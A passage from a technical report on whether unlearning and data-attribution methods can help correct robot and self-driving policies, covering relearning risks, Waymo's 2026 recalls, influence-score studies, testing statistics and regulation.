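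A suppressed behaviour could return if later changes weaken the suppression. Suppose bad data gave a driving policy log-odds of +4 for a dangerous action, and an edit subtracted 6, leaving −2, or a probability of 12%. If further training undid half of the edit, the log-odds would rise to +1 and the probability to 73%. A policy retrained without the bad data might also start at −2, but it would never have learned the +4. If further training undid half of what it had learned, its log-odds would rise only to −1 and the probability to 27%.

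Even compressing a policy can partly undo an edit. Developers often round a policy's weights to fit it onto a small computer, and this can erase small changes. For example, if an edit moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, rounding to one decimal place returns it to 0.5. In *VLA-Forget*, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the safety violation rate from 5% to 8% after an edit with the paper's own method, and from 5% to 16% after gradient ascent. The paper leaves open whether its method removes the underlying knowledge or mainly keeps it from showing in the policy's behavior.

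The evidence on further training comes mainly from language models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning on the forgotten text quickly restored it. Harmless data can have the same effect. In the paper's example, the forgotten information returned after training on sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones but about different people or things, and did not return after training on sentences about the same people or things in a different form.

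Robots may have a similar vulnerability, because developers often train them on new tasks with demonstrations that closely resemble the old ones. If unlearning has removed a robot's ability to pick up a knife, training it to pick up spoons might restore that ability. Neither *VLA-Forget* nor the SOUL study reports a test of this kind.

Further training can also weaken an unwanted behaviour if the new data consistently correct it. In the simulations of Pathak and Krishna, one user had taught a robot arm to put objects down outside the goal. After that user left, two rounds of corrections from the remaining users reduced this behaviour to 7% of episodes, compared with 15% for a robot that the harmful user had never trained. The behaviour faded quickly because the remaining users corrected it every time it appeared.

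Attempts to remove a user's influence directly did more damage. Gradient ascent lowered the arm's success rate from 76% to 54%. Deleting a user's separate adapter lowered it to 2%, because the adapters had been trained together and depended on one another.

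## What could removal contribute before a robot or self-driving car is deployed?

Removal is worth adding only where it does something existing measures cannot. Developers of driverless cars already correct faults by training on new data, updating other software and restricting where the cars drive. In the United States, a safety defect also leads to a recall, which can be a remote software update.

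### How Waymo corrects its cars

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, describes its process in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025):

1. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs of its driverless cars. (This is not the value network that PPO calls a critic.)
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same situations and trains the driving policy on it.
3. It tests the new policy in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix.
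4. It deploys the policy only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

The simulated traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves, which Waymo (2026) calls essential for understanding complex interactions. Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases safety-relevant software, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

This process repairs a policy by adding good examples. Waymo does not mention influence scores or unlearning in its description of the process, and the driving studies described below contain no evidence that any developer uses either on a deployed policy. Companies publish few details of their training, so some may use these methods privately.

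Waymo's design would also make removal harder. The policy in the car is a small "student" model that learned from a larger "teacher". If Waymo deleted a drive from the student's training data, that drive could still influence the student through the teacher. The driving policy, the simulator and the Critic also build on the same foundation model, so a drive used to train that model could affect both the policy and the tests meant to catch its mistakes.

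### Faults that came back

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones of closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, began installing new software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave these zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed the cars when they might be in one.

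The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

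Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a recall on 19 November, before it had finished a remedy, as reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from these events. It filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars responded to police officers directing traffic at junctions. It had already completed the software update for that problem on 6 November.

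An earlier update may also have failed. Waymo's fix for cars that passed stopped school buses dates to November 2025, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Claims Journal reports that a year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it.

For other faults, the first remedy only restricted the car's operation. On faster roads, Waymo's software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 while it developed a final remedy.

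These accounts don't show that harmful training data caused the faults. In its filing on construction zones, Waymo wrote that the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the zone, or both. Removal might help if the training data contained drives that swerved into closed lanes, but if the data contained too few closed lanes, Waymo would need to add examples.

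Waymo trains on its driverless cars' own experience. If its Critic overlooked a drive through a closed lane, the next policy might learn from it as an example of normal driving. Attribution might catch harmful drives that enter the data this way.

### Influence scores for driving planners

In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026; not the ATHENA group) tested influence scores on planners. These policies turn camera images and the car's current motion into a path for the next four seconds. The researchers scored 208,413 synthetic demonstrations and evaluated the retrained planners in NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades planned paths out of 100 for safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort.

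The score of demonstration $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \sum_j A_j\, g_{ij}$$

$g_{ij}$ estimates how much training on demonstration $i$ would reduce the planner's copying error in test scene $j$. The weight $A_j$ is positive if the planner scored above its average in that scene and negative if it scored below. A high $\psi_i$ marks demonstration $i$ as useful.

PAD's negative weights are a questionable choice for safety. Suppose a planner scores 90 in one scene and 30 in another, which gives weights of +1 and −1. A demonstration that reduces copying error by 0.2 in both scenes then gets a value of zero, and one that reduces it by 0.2 only in the second scene gets −0.2. CUPID can sensibly count failures against a demonstration because it uses the robot's own actions in the failed run. PAD instead measures error against a recorded reference path, which is usually worth copying even where the planner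 did badly.

The scores still had some predictive value. Xu and colleagues sorted the demonstrations into five equal groups by score, then removed one group at a time and retrained the DiffusionDrive planner. The planner scored 84.31 when trained on all the data. Removing either of the two lowest-scoring groups raised this by 0.70 or 1.41 points, and removing any of the others lowered it, by 1.30 points for the highest-scoring group. They report a rank correlation of −0.9 between a group's average score and the effect of removing it, with a p-value of 0.037. The evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests, because it relies on an approximation that is poor for five data points. Counting all 120 possible orderings gives a p-value of 0.083.

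The averages also hide serious losses in individual scenes. Removing either of the two "harmful" groups made the planner worse in more than 2,500 scenes, and in 310 to 418 of these its score fell by more than 50 points. Removing the most useful group caused drops that large in 411 scenes.

Adding only the top-scoring synthetic demonstrations worked better than adding all of them. DiffusionDrive scored 88.3 when trained on real data plus the top-scoring quarter, compared with 85.7 with a random quarter and 85.5 with the whole set. With the top quarter, it did worse than a planner trained only on real data in 11.6% of scenes, compared with 32.2% with the whole set. On a harder benchmark, adding the top quarter to the real data raised the overall score from 27.9 to 32.9, but lowered the second-stage score for staying on the drivable area from 72.2 to 69.7.

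A demonstration's score for one planner barely predicted its score for another. Across three planners, the rank correlations between scores were 0.03 to 0.11. The top-scoring quarters for any two planners shared 14.6% to 15.5% of their combined demonstrations, close to the 14.3% that two random quarters would share. Xu and colleagues conclude that a demonstration's value depends on the policy. Noise in the scores could also explain part of the result, and comparing two training runs of the same planner would help separate the explanations. Either way, a developer cannot assume that a list of harmful drives still applies after changing the planner.

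### Tracing a safety violation

Average driving scores mix safety with comfort and progress. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group that repaired the cup-placing arm) instead traces violations of specific safety limits to training data, and lists safety cases for certification as one use. It replaces the usual copying error with a penalty that grows as the system crosses a limit, such as a maximum temperature or tilt, and combines this score with two others that account for the order of events.

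One of the other methods weights each step by how much the system would have magnified an initial disturbance by that point. If every step magnifies disturbances by 10%, the twentieth step after the start gets about 5.5 times the weight of the first, even with the method's discount. This seems backwards for finding the cause of a crash, because an early steering error has the most time to grow.

Li and colleagues used six small simulated tasks, none of which involved driving on a road, and planted faulty demonstrations among the 100 for each task. They measured how often a faulty demonstration ranked above a good one, where 0.5 is chance. When a tenth of the demonstrations were faulty, the combined method scored 0.92 in a heating and cooling task, while an ordinary influence function scored 0.50. In a spacecraft landing task, the combined method scored 0.67 and the influence function 0.68.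 Across 24 settings, the combined method did better in 18, tied in two and did worse in four, but each result averages only three runs and some vary widely.

A related driving paper, *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), estimates how a planner would improve with more data from each category of driving. Its method outperformed other selection methods with up to 80% less data. Most of the team works at NVIDIA, which shows industry interest in choosing training data. However, the method assesses data by category, so it could not identify one bad drive.

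"Attribution" has a second meaning in this field. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) traces a planned path to parts of the current camera images, and finds that relying too heavily on some parts predicts collision risk. This could help detect a dangerous plan, but it does not identify the training data behind that plan.

### How much testing would an edited policy need?

If serious events happen independently at a constant rate of one per million kilometres, the chance of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$. This falls to 5% at about 3 million kilometres. A developer therefore needs that much driving without a serious event to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million kilometres. If one event occurs, the required distance rises to 4.7 million kilometres.

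A hundred cars that each drove 300 km a day would take 100 days to cover 3 million kilometres. If the test concerns driving past closed lanes, and one kilometre in 10,000 runs past one, only 300 km of that distance would be relevant. Simulation can supply many more closed lanes, but its results are only as reliable as its models of real cones, workers and traffic.

Repeating the road test after every edit would use up the time saved by not retraining. To reuse the earlier test results, the developer would have to prove that the edited policy drives almost exactly like the tested one.

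Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Imagine two cars that start in the same state, meet the same traffic and choose the same action as often as their probabilities allow. At each decision they differ with probability at most $\delta$, and until they differ they stay in the same state. Over $T$ decisions,

$$P(\text{the drives differ}) \le T\delta$$

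For example, a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. To keep the chance that the hour's drive differs below 0.1%, $\delta$ must be below 0.001/36,000, or about 3 in 100 million.

Even a 0.1% limit would be too loose for the road-test evidence to apply to the edited car. At 50 km/h, one serious event per million kilometres is a 0.005% chance of an event per hour. The limit is 20 times larger, so in the worst case the edited car could have 21 serious events per million kilometres. Limiting the increase to 0.1 events per million kilometres would require a $\delta$ of about 1.4 in 10 billion.

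The bound is pessimistic, because most differences between two drives are harmless. It is also useless for the many planners that always output one exact steering angle. If two such policies' angles always differ by a hundredth of a degree, the policies never choose the same action and $\delta$ is 1. A developer would then need another kind of proof, such as one that small steering differences stay small.

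A repair also has to change the car's behaviour in some states. If behaviour changes only in those states, the chance of a different drive is at most the chance that the old car would reach one of them, plus $T\delta$ for the rest. An operating restriction, such as keeping the car off freeways, fits this pattern. The car still uses the tested policy on city streets, so most of the evidence from those streets remains valid. Editing a network's shared weights, however, could change the car's steering on any road.

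Even exact unlearning can produce a policy that nobody has road-tested, because its result matches what retraining without the removed data would produce. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's method usually leaves the finished policy unchanged, so the earlier test results still apply, but any fault in the policy also remains.

### Where a quick edit could help

In May, Waymo needed one day to restrict freeway driving and another four weeks to begin installing the software fix. An unlearning method that takes minutes would have shortened those four weeks only by the time spent on training. Waymo's filing does not separate training time from the time spent on diagnosis, other software changes and testing.

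A quick edit is more useful when a restriction is impractical. A robotaxi company can keep its cars off freeways, but it cannot easily keep them off every street with a school bus. A household robot with one dangerous behavior might have to stop working altogether. The developer could edit the policy, test it in the situations where it failed and in similar ones, and use it under tighter limits until a retrained policy is ready.

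A rule outside the policy would often be simpler than removal. Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks each planned path before the car follows it. A rule there could reject paths into closed lanes without changing the policy's weights, as long as the car recognised the closure. Similarly, for robots, a command to hold still worked better than making the policy forget a task.

Ordinary retraining could then be the permanent repair. A developer who regularly trains new versions can leave the harmful drives out of the next one, provided the teacher and any other models it learns from were also trained without them. The developer could use influence scores to shortlist potentially harmful drives to check.

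### What standards and law require of training data

Two voluntary standards deal with training data for vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in safety-related systems of road vehicles. Developers who follow it manage a dataset throughout its life, from setting safety requirements for the data to checking and maintaining it. UL 4600 covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. Developers who follow it prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The safety case has to address the data used for machine learning and the effects of later changes.

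Neither standard requires influence scores or unlearning. A developer could use attribution as evidence that it had looked for harmful data, but it would be poor evidence that none remained, because influence scores weakly match the results of retraining.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Developers must also document where the data came from and how they selected and cleaned them. These duties do not yet apply to AI in regulated products.

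These duties will not apply directly to cars, which fall under the EU's vehicle-approval law. The Act only requires future rules on AI safety components under that law to take its requirements into account. Under the Act's original 2024 text, the duties could apply directly to robots if their AI served as a safety component and machinery law required an outside assessment. That might include a system that stops an arm when a person comes near, but not a policy that only sorts parcels.

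### A record for investigators

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In a case like this, a record of the training data could show whether the policy had learned from similar scenes and whether a recent edit had removed any of them, but not whether the car should have driven more slowly.

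To let someone else repeat an attribution or a removal, the developer would have to keep:

- the exact data and the saved policy from each stage of training
- the order of the data and the random seeds
- the forget set, the reason for choosing it, and the settings of the edit
- the test results before and after, including the worst scenes

Pathak and Krishna found that the order of the training data matters even when the data were collected independently. An investigator who replayed the training without the original order could mistake the effect of a different order for the effect of removing the data.

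Such a record can conflict with an erasure request, because the developer may have to delete the footage an investigator would want. The developer could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each deleted file, if the law allowed it. Investigators could then check whether a surviving copy matched the deleted file, but they could not repeat the attribution from the fingerprint alone.
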